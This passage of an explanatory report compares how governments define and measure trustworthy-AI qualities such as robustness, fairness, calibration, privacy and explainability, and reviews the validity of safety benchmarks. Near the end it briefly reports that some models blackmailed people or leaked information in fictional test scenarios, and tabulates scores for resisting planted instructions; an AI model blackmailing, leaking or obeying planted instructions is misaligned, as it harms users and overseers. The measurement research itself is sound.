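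The list got some use. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quotes the list's definition of accountability. The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* describes an event where officials put off the repository of metrics to "the longer term" and said that the Council would not produce standards. There is no sign that they ever built the repository. A timeline by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, shows no ministerial meeting of the Council after April 2024.

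The OECD already runs a public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, to which anyone can submit a metric. The EU and the United States had hoped to add to it. The catalogue helps people find existing metrics, but when it lists several for fairness, two regulators still have to agree on which one to use.

### Robustness: one word with two tests

Negotiators of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council list settled a difference over robustness by combining two definitions. The American side used an ISO/IEC definition, in which a robust system keeps performing equally well "under a variety of circumstances". The European side used one from the Commission's expert group, which has a technical part and a social part. The social part requires the system to take account of the context and environment it operates in, so that it does no unintentional harm. The agreed definition contains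 the American wording and the European social part.

Under the American definition, a tester could assess a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit by asking it 1,000 questions, then asking them again with spelling mistakes, slang and missing words. If it gets 90% right the first time and 88% the second, it has kept its level of performance well.

A tester working on social robustness would have to study the people who use the chatbot. Claimants might mistake its answer for an official decision and miss the deadline for an appeal. The tester could find this out by interviewing claimants or following their cases, but not by adding more spelling mistakes. One government could run the spelling test and another could study claimants, and both could cite the joint definition and report that the chatbot is robust.

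Researchers mostly work on the technical part. Toney-Wails and colleagues read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 that mentioned robustness and found that most used the term in the ISO/IEC sense. The papers often claimed that one method was more robust than another. Such comparisons help an engineer choose a method, but a regulator needs to know whether either method is robust enough.

### Fairness: outcomes or procedure

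The EU-US experts defined bias, harmful bias, systemic bias and discrimination. They did not define fairness, transparency, explainability or privacy, even though their definition of trustworthy AI includes a version of each of them.

Countries can define fairness very differently. *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023) compares official guidance from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Canada connect fairness with avoiding discrimination. Only Japan names specific categories to protect, such as age, gender, nationality, race and religion. Canada relies on procedural fairness, an established idea in its law. Under this principle, people who apply to the government for something are entitled to an impartial decision without undue delay, the reasons for it, and a hearing in response.

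A tester checking for discrimination in a program that decides disability grant applications would compare the program's decisions or errors across groups of applicants, using one of several fairness formulas. Japan's guidance suggests which groups to start with, but elsewhere the tester would have to choose them or take them from other laws.

A tester concerned with procedural fairness would instead check a sample of case files for how long each decision took, whether applicants received reasons and whether they had a chance to respond. A program that wrongly refused the same share of every group, and never explained why, could pass the discrimination test and fail this one. Prompt decisions and clear letters could also earn a program a good result on procedure even if it refused women more often than equally qualified men, unless the check for impartiality detected this.

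Probasco and Curlee don't regard such differences as substantial disagreements, but warn that they can cause problems once countries build detailed rules on top of their principles. Requiring both kinds of evidence would be a fairly simple solution for fairness. It would cost more, but a system can satisfy both requirements at once.

Requirements for explanations could be harder to reconcile. Canada expects its government to explain what data it used to train a system, but another country might object to disclosing such data for security or privacy reasons. An extra test would not help, because one side would be asking for evidence that the other wants to withhold.

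Changing a definition can also change what counts as a problem. The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list of terms defined AI bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. The second edition defines bias as any differential treatment of different groups and has a separate entry for harmful bias. A medical program that correctly recommends different doses for men and women would count as biased only under the second definition. A report that a system "shows bias" is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know which edition the testers used.

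Technical researchers often use "bias" in yet another sense. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the 50 most cited abstracts mentioning bias used the word technically, for instance for the adjustable numbers inside a model, while about a third dealt with racial or gender bias. A regulator who asks engineers to "remove bias" could confuse them.

### How a crosswalk works and how it fails

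Governments that can't agree on one framework can still link their frameworks with a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement in one framework with the nearest requirement in another. In 2023, NIST and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify. A company that has done the work for one framework can use a crosswalk to see what it still has to do for the other.

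To make a table comparing two frameworks, officials first split each framework into single requirements, since a clause about "safety and security" may need two rows. They then look for the closest counterpart to each requirement and record whether the two are equivalent, one is broader, or no counterpart exists. Finally, they should note what evidence each side would accept, although this step is easy to leave out.

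The example below uses the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council list, which shows the definitions each side started with. The last column is one way a crosswalk's makers could complete those definitions.

| Term | European definition | American definition | Relation and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tolerance | keeps operating properly when some components fail | continues normal operation despite hardware or software faults | Nearly equivalent. Disable a component and see whether the system still works. |
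| Robustness | performs appropriately in its setting and takes account of its social context | maintains its performance under a variety of circumstances | The European one is broader. Both need stress tests, and the European one also needs a study of real use. |
| Safety | limits the risk of accidents from mistakes in design or training | does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | They overlap. One points to a review of how developers built the system, the other to tests under stated conditions. |
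| Reliability | behaves as expected, even on new kinds of input | gives first estimates close to later ones | The same word for different properties. One needs unfamiliar inputs, the other repeated estimates. |

The row on reliability shows how a crosswalk can fail, because the headings match but the definitions differ. Suppose a program for checking photographs of moles answers "harmless" every time. It is perfectly reliable under the American definition, because its first and later answers are always identical, but it would fail under the European one as soon as a tester showed it a cancerous mole. A company could use the crosswalk to present its repeat tests as proof of reliability in Europe, and a reader could not tell from the table that this was wrong.

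The opposite error is also possible, because two frameworks can use different words for the same property. NIST distinguishes explainability, which concerns how a system works, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means. Toney-Wails and colleagues point out that Amazon's definitions are nearly the reverse of NIST's. A crosswalk between the two would mostly have to match one side's "explainable" with the other's "interpretable".

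Sometimes two organisations define a quality the same way but rely on different evidence for it. When AI Verify launched, its software tested fairness, explainability and robustness, while companies documented their processes to cover the other qualities. A regulator who wanted test results on safety would not get them from a completed checklist, even if the regulator and AI Verify defined safety the same way.

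A simple way to check a row is to try to think of a system that would pass on one side and fail on the other. If there is one, the row should not be marked as equivalent, though it may still be useful in one direction. In the table above, good evidence of robustness in the European sense would include most of what an American tester needs, but not the reverse.

Crosswalks also go out of date. An early draft of NIST's framework came with a mapping to the OECD principles and the proposed AI Act, but the final version did not. Probasco and Curlee found this understandable because such documents change so quickly. During their research, governments substantially revised or added to three of the national documents they were comparing. A crosswalk therefore needs to state which version of each framework it covers and to have someone responsible for updating it.

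Officials can reduce the work by mapping every framework to a common hub. Six frameworks need 15 crosswalks if officials compare every pair, but only five if one of the six serves as the hub. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has done something similar, comparing several frameworks across the four functions in NIST's framework. But small mismatches add up. If one country's definition of "reliability" roughly matches the hub's, and the hub's roughly matches another country's, the two countries may still be testing different things. Officials would also need to check all five crosswalks whenever the hub changed, and NIST's framework is about to change.

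## Turning a quality into a number

Once negotiators agree on what a quality means, someone still has to decide how to measure it. The work has five steps, and two laboratories that make a different choice at any of them can get different numbers for the same system. An airline that wants to know whether its customer service agent is reliable might go through them like this:

1. State the construct, including the system and its use: the agent handles refund requests reliably.
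2. List its parts. The agent should treat the same request the same way every time, cope with unusual wording and recognise when it may be wrong.
3. Choose what to observe. Testers send 100 old requests five times each and compare the agent's decisions with the airline's policy.
4. Choose the scoring rule. Testers could count correct decisions, or count the requests that the agent got right all five times.
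5. Choose how to combine the results. Testers could average the parts, report the worst one or publish them separately.

The scoring rule alone can change the result a lot. An agent with a 90% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 90% under one of the two rules in step 4 and 59% under the other.

The list of parts also depends on who writes it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means. A country that joins after others have listed the parts can therefore influence little more than the details.

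Following the steps produces a number, but it takes separate tests of validity to show that the number measures the construct.

### Reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked through all these steps for AI agents. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power treat reliability, and divided the concept into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their definition is much broader than the American one in the EU-US talks, which covered little more than consistency.

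They proposed twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Part | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| Consistency | mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that testers must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
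| Consistency | resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | faults | accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | environment | accuracy after changes such as new date formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | prompts | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
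| Predictability | calibration | 1 − expected calibration error |
| Predictability | discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | harm | 1 − average severity when it does break one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

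Outcome consistency distinguishes between agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. The first completes the same 60 out of 100 tasks on every run, so p is either 1 or 0 for each task and its score is 1. The second succeeds in three of its five attempts at every task, so p is 0.6 and its score is 0.04. A company could use the first agent for the 60 tasks it completes and give the other 40 to staff, but it couldn't predict which attempts the second agent would fail.

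An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so the metric is only useful alongside accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs per task. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.1 with ten. Laboratories would need to agree on the number of runs before comparing results. They would also need to cite the right version of the paper, because an earlier draft contained a mistake in how this metric was calculated.

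The robustness ratios have a similar limitation. The housing benefit chatbot whose accuracy fell from 90% to 88% when users made spelling mistakes would score 0.98, while a much worse chatbot that got 30% right both times would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracting the product from 1. An agent that does serious harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. They therefore recommend treating safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier metric.

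The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, and the testers also reworded instructions and made tools fail at random.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. All the models had fairly low outcome consistency, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

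These results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the safety violations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Dropping the faulty tasks noticeably improved the agents' measured calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

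More consistency isn't always better, either. Someone using an agent to brainstorm would not want the same ideas every time.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual metric is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines using equally wide bins. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

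ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 100 answers and bins ten points wide.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 14 (70%) | 15 points | 3 points |
| 60–70% | 40 | 65% | 22 (55%) | 10 points | 4 points |
| 90–100% | 40 | 95% | 34 (85%) | 10 points | 4 points |

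The ECE is 11 points, or 0.11. If the testers had used bins 25 points wide, the top two rows would have merged. The model was underconfident in one row and overconfident in the other, so the errors would have offset each other, giving the merged bin an average confidence of 62% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE would have dropped to 5 points without any change in the model.

Language models are especially prone to this problem because they tend to express their confidence in a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 differed by up to about 13% between using 10 bins and using 20. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found a larger effect when comparing Anthropic's Sonnet 5 with another model, Jev. With equally wide bins, Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.075 and Jev had 0.157. With equal numbers of answers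 in each bin, Sonnet 5 had 0.156 and Jev had 0.154, so Sonnet 5's advantage disappeared.

Some findings hold no matter how testers choose the bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried between 5 and 25 bins and each time found that two models were less well calibrated in other languages than in English.

Agreeing on bins would not solve a deeper problem, which is that ECE can favor the less useful model. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and always states 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Another model also gets 70 right, but states 90% confidence for every right answer and 30% for every wrong one. It would be far more useful, yet its ECE is 16 points.

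Something similar happens with real models. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence on 842 questions with a measure taken from their internal workings. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, partly because it stayed close to the overall share of right answers, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

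The Brier score avoids both problems. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², so it needs no bins. Lower scores are better. The model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.21, while the more useful one scores 0.034. The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. However, the score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a regulator needs other metrics to find out which of the two is at fault.

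ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Somebody who guessed at random among the four options and admitted it, by stating 25% confidence, would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The best two scored 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for the most accurate model.

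ffrench-Constant and colleagues also had to decide what to do when a model refused to answer. They counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, although many of the refusals were about copyright and had nothing to do with uncertainty. Leaving refusals out would have helped models that refuse the hardest questions.

### Privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an organisation releases, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. The organisation stays within the limit by adding random noise to its calculations. The number epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy.

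Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, explain it by comparing two neighbouring databases, which typically differ in one person's record. For any possible result,

probability of the result from one database ≤ e^ε × probability of the result from the other

If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by at most 11%. If ε is 1, one can be up to 2.7 times the other, and if ε is 5, up to 148 times.

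Epsilon therefore limits how well an attacker can work out which database the organisation used, and so whether it contains a certain person's record. Suppose the attacker wrongly says "yes" for 5% of the people who are not in the data. The attacker can then correctly identify at most about 14% of the people who are in the data if ε is 1, and about 95% if ε is 3. Actual attackers may identify far fewer.

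Epsilon does not limit what people can learn about someone from general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can apply that finding to a smoker who never took part. Near and Darais (2023) write in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, that any harm from the analysis could have happened even if the person had not contributed data.

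Near and Darais give two reasons why organisations can report the same epsilon but offer different protection. First, many guarantees include a second number, delta (δ), which loosens the limit slightly, and epsilons with different deltas are not directly comparable. Second, the organisations may protect different amounts of data. If one protects each message and another protects everything a person has written, an epsilon of 1 is a much weaker guarantee from the first. For someone who wrote 100 messages, the first organisation's guarantee could be as weak as an epsilon of 100 for everything they wrote.

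The 2020 US census shows how much the reporting method can change a privacy figure. The Census Bureau published an epsilon of 19.61 for one set of data, which would allow a result to be over 300 million times as likely under one version of the data as under another that differs in one person's record. Terada and colleagues found that most of this epsilon came from converting the original guarantee into a standard format. From the original guarantee, they calculated an equivalent epsilon of 2.94 for an attacker with a 5% false alarm rate and 4.25 for one with a 1% rate. Under their formula, the first attacker could still detect up to about 95% of cases and the second up to about 70%. The lower figures describe the guarantee better, but they don't show that privacy is strong.

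*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that differential privacy is a property of the process that produced a model, so testers can't read epsilon directly from the finished model. They have to examine how the developer trained it, or attack it and count how often the attacks extract personal information.

Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, asked 13 privacy experts about metrics for artificial records that imitate real ones. The experts agreed that epsilon is not an adequate measure unless it is close to zero, and that testers should check differentially private data for disclosure just as they would any other data. They agreed on 10 of 11 statements and remained uncertain about the other, a suggested numerical benchmark for how well an attacker can tell whose records went into the data. They therefore found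 it easier to agree on how to measure privacy than on how much is enough. NIST likewise finalised its guidelines in 2025 without a general rule for balancing privacy against usefulness.

### Explainability

Explainability has no agreed metric, mainly because there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. If a bank's program refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, testers could judge that explanation by raising the income on the application and seeing whether the decision changes. They could ask people who have read the explanation to predict the program's other decisions, or ask applicants whether they found it satisfying. They could also follow applicants who acted on the explanation and see whether they later got a loan.

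These tests can favour different explanations. An explanation that mentions only income is easy to understand, but it might leave out the applicant's postcode, which also affected the decision. A list of 200 factors with their exact weights would be more faithful to the program but almost useless to the applicant, though an auditor looking for discrimination would prefer it.

Even the test that changes the applicant's income is not fully objective, because testers who alter the facts in different ways can get different scores for the same explanation. Changing one fact can also create an unrealistic applicant, such as someone with no income and a large mortgage, and the program may respond strangely.

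Mattioli and colleagues want assessors to follow rigorous procedures to manage this subjectivity. They also had trouble deciding whether to put explainability under ethics or under how people interact with a system, since it concerns both, and they describe their choice as arbitrary.

Countries could make progress by choosing a narrower quality to measure. For instance, they might require that most applicants who read an explanation of a decision can name a change that would reverse it. Testers could measure that fairly easily, but an auditor could not tell from the result whether the program discriminates.

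### Fairness

Fairness has the opposite problem, because it has several precise metrics that can contradict each other. Imagine a program that flags benefit claims for investigation if they seem to contain an error. The share of claims that contain an error, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the claims with errors and 20% of those without.

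| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| Claims with an error | 50 | 20 |
| Claims with an error that the program flags | 40 | 16 |
| Claims without an error that it flags | 10 | 16 |
| All flagged claims | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

An official who compares error rates would call the program fair, because honest claimants in both groups have the same 20% chance of being investigated. Another who looks at the flagged claims would object that half the investigations in group B find nothing, compared with a fifth in group A.

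Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and PPV is the share of flags that are right. FPR is the share of claims without an error that the program flags, and FNR is the share of claims with an error that it misses. Suppose the developer wants flags to be right 80% of the time in group B as well, while still catching 80% of the errors. The FPR in group B must then be 5%. Honest claimants in group A would be four times as likely to be investigated as those in group B.

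Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true because the reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. These rates may reflect how the police treat different groups, since the data record only offences known to the authorities.

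Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about programs that give each person a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, 30% turn out to be positive cases, such as defendants who reoffend.
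- The average score of people who are positive cases is the same in both groups.
- The average score of people who are negative cases is the same in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score would meet all three, but the scores would be of little use. The theorem applies to human judges as well as computer programs. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, because a method that nearly meets all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

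This limits what negotiators can achieve. If one country requires flags to be equally accurate across groups and another requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives, a company may be unable to satisfy both with the same program. Better engineering would help only if it made the program almost perfect. Negotiators can reconcile fair outcomes with fair procedure by demanding evidence of both, but that approach doesn't work for these two requirements.

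Countries could still agree to publish the same counts for each group, as in the table above. Each government could then calculate the measure its own law uses and decide how large a difference to allow.

### Composite scores

Buyers and ministers often want a single number for overall trustworthiness. To get one, designers first have to put the separate qualities on a common scale. Mattioli and colleagues suggest a scale from 0, where a quality is absent, to 1, where a system fully satisfies the requirement. A percentage of correct answers is easy to convert to this scale, but an epsilon of 3 is harder because somebody has to decide how satisfactory it is.

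The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* describes one proposal, named after fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. Under each heading, assessors rate each risk from 0 to 10 on how rarely it occurs (O), how mild its consequences would be (S) and how likely someone is to detect it (D), with 10 the most trustworthy rating. The score for a risk is the cube root of O × S × D.

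In the institute's example, a program that selects job applicants might make biased decisions because of what users type in. The assessor rates this fairness risk 9, 5 and 8, which gives a score of 7.1. The other four headings score 5.2, 6.9, 6.0 and 5.5. The total is 6.24 out of 10 with the institute's weights and would be 6.14 with equal weights. Because the ratings are multiplied, a single zero reduces the score for that risk to zero. The designers also let a sufficiently serious risk reduce the whole score to zero.

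The ratings are personal judgements, as the institute acknowledges. If a second assessor judged the consequences of every risk to be milder, rating them two points higher, the equally weighted total would rise from 6.14 to 7.01. The headings also differ from those other researchers use. The FRIES example lists varying outputs on repeated runs under robustness, while Rabanser and colleagues would count them as poor consistency.

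Even if everyone agreed on the scores, the weights could decide which system wins. Suppose two systems score as follows on three qualities.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 90 | 70 |
| Fairness | 60 | 85 |
| Privacy | 75 | 75 |
| Total with double weight on robustness | 78.75 | 75 |
| Total with double weight on fairness | 71.25 | 78.75 |

Two governments could rank the same AI systems differently, without either being mistaken, if one cares most about robustness and the other about fairness. *FederatedTrust* (2023), which scores models trained on data that stays with many separate owners, lets users set the weight given to each quality, but says that choosing the weights is difficult because the qualities trade off against each other.

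A weighted average also lets a system make up for a bad result on one quality with a good result on another, so X could offset unfair decisions by coping well with spelling mistakes. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a weighted sum also treats the qualities as independent, when they often interact. They suggest more complicated formulas that take the interactions into account, but negotiators would then have to agree on even more numbers.

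Governments would find it easier to agree on the separate scores. If they published those alongside any total, a country that disliked the weights could apply its own without repeating the tests.

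## Checking that a metric measures what it claims to

Publishing separate scores helps only if each score measures the quality in its name. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case where one didn't. American health providers used software to pick patients for extra care. They wanted the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted each patient's future costs. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had often cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Even with perfect cost predictions, the software could therefore have picked the wrong people. In one program that used such software, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

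Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it claims to measure. Reliability, in the statistical sense, is whether repeated measurements agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable, but its readings are wrong. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. It also depends on how the metric is used, so evidence from one setting may not apply to another country or language.

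### Four checks

Evaluators first have to write down what they mean to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, like measuring democracy or ideology. They separate four levels: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instruments and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The definition might name specific groups and patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases. The instruments would include instructions for the people who count those patterns.

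AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to the instruments for measuring it, without first writing a definition. When two countries then get different scores, they can't easily tell whether they disagree about what the term means or about how to measure it. Writing the definition separately also lets people without technical staff take part in the argument about what the term means, which is the one that matters most to them.

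The first check is coverage, or whether the metric includes everything important about the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, the program that rates criminal defendants, counts someone as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years. This misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. In the example of demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine a disabled reviewer pointing out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". This check takes little effort, but it works only if the list is seen by people who can spot its errors.

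Evaluators can also check whether a metric agrees with other measures of the same construct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models similarly, but the correlation between rankings from two benchmarks of bias, refusal or unsafe-content detection was often close to zero or negative. This may be because "bias" covers several different things rather than because the benchmarks are badly made, but in either case a promise to test for bias means little unless it specifies a benchmark.

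In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement about the safety of AI agents. The table shows four of the 18 models they tested on the same three benchmarks. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Recognises harmless behaviour (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
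| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. AgentHarm treats a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't do the tasks. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so they can all be valid, but a government can't substitute one for another.

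The third check is whether a metric's results differ from those of metrics for other things. BBQ, a common bias benchmark, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that just reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This is a serious problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

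A benchmark's rankings can depend more on how it scores answers than on what it claims to measure. Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In the same study, whether two benchmarks both used an LLM judge was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they claimed to measure the same thing.

A quick test of separation is to score a strategy that involves no judgement at all. R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

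F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of 21 real models. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5.

The last check is whether the metric predicts outcomes that it doesn't already include. The health-care software also failed this check, because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For a chatbot, evaluators could check whether versions with worse scores for demeaning text get more user complaints. This is probably the most useful check for a regulator, but it requires data on real use, which companies hold.

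Researchers can often only compare one test with another. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Since both tests count compliance with harmful requests, this is better evidence that the tests agree than that they have predictive value. Small samples can also mislead. The same team found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18 models.

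### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Few benchmark developers run all these checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine experts then picked out 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One expert per article answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark measured, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it.

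| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reuse data from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 42.6% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Contested concepts such as harmlessness accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The figure for evidence of validity is based on a loose standard, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

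The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Still, the 16% for statistics is so low that a few coding mistakes would not change the conclusion.

In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Their example of an unrepresentative sample is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. It uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger ones. Negotiators could ask for the completed checklist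 before they discuss a benchmark.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues tested separation on a large scale in *Safetywashing* (2024), asking whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. They used a statistical method to reduce 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated these scores with the models' safety scores, where higher meant safer.

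| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

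"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on about half the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with general capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

A high correlation shows only that a rise in the score is weak evidence of any specific work on safety. The quality being measured may still be important. Someone who asks a chatbot about medicines is safer if the chatbot knows which beliefs are myths, even if that knowledge came from more training data. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random scores would have a correlation near zero.

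The study also found a drawback of the Brier score. Across models, its correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test was 0.955, compared with 0.20 for a binned calibration error. A regulator who ranked models by Brier score would mostly be ranking them by accuracy.

Later results don't support a general rule. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did better at ordinary customer-service tasks but were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation in the fictional scenarios weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, though capability alone did not make them reliably safe.

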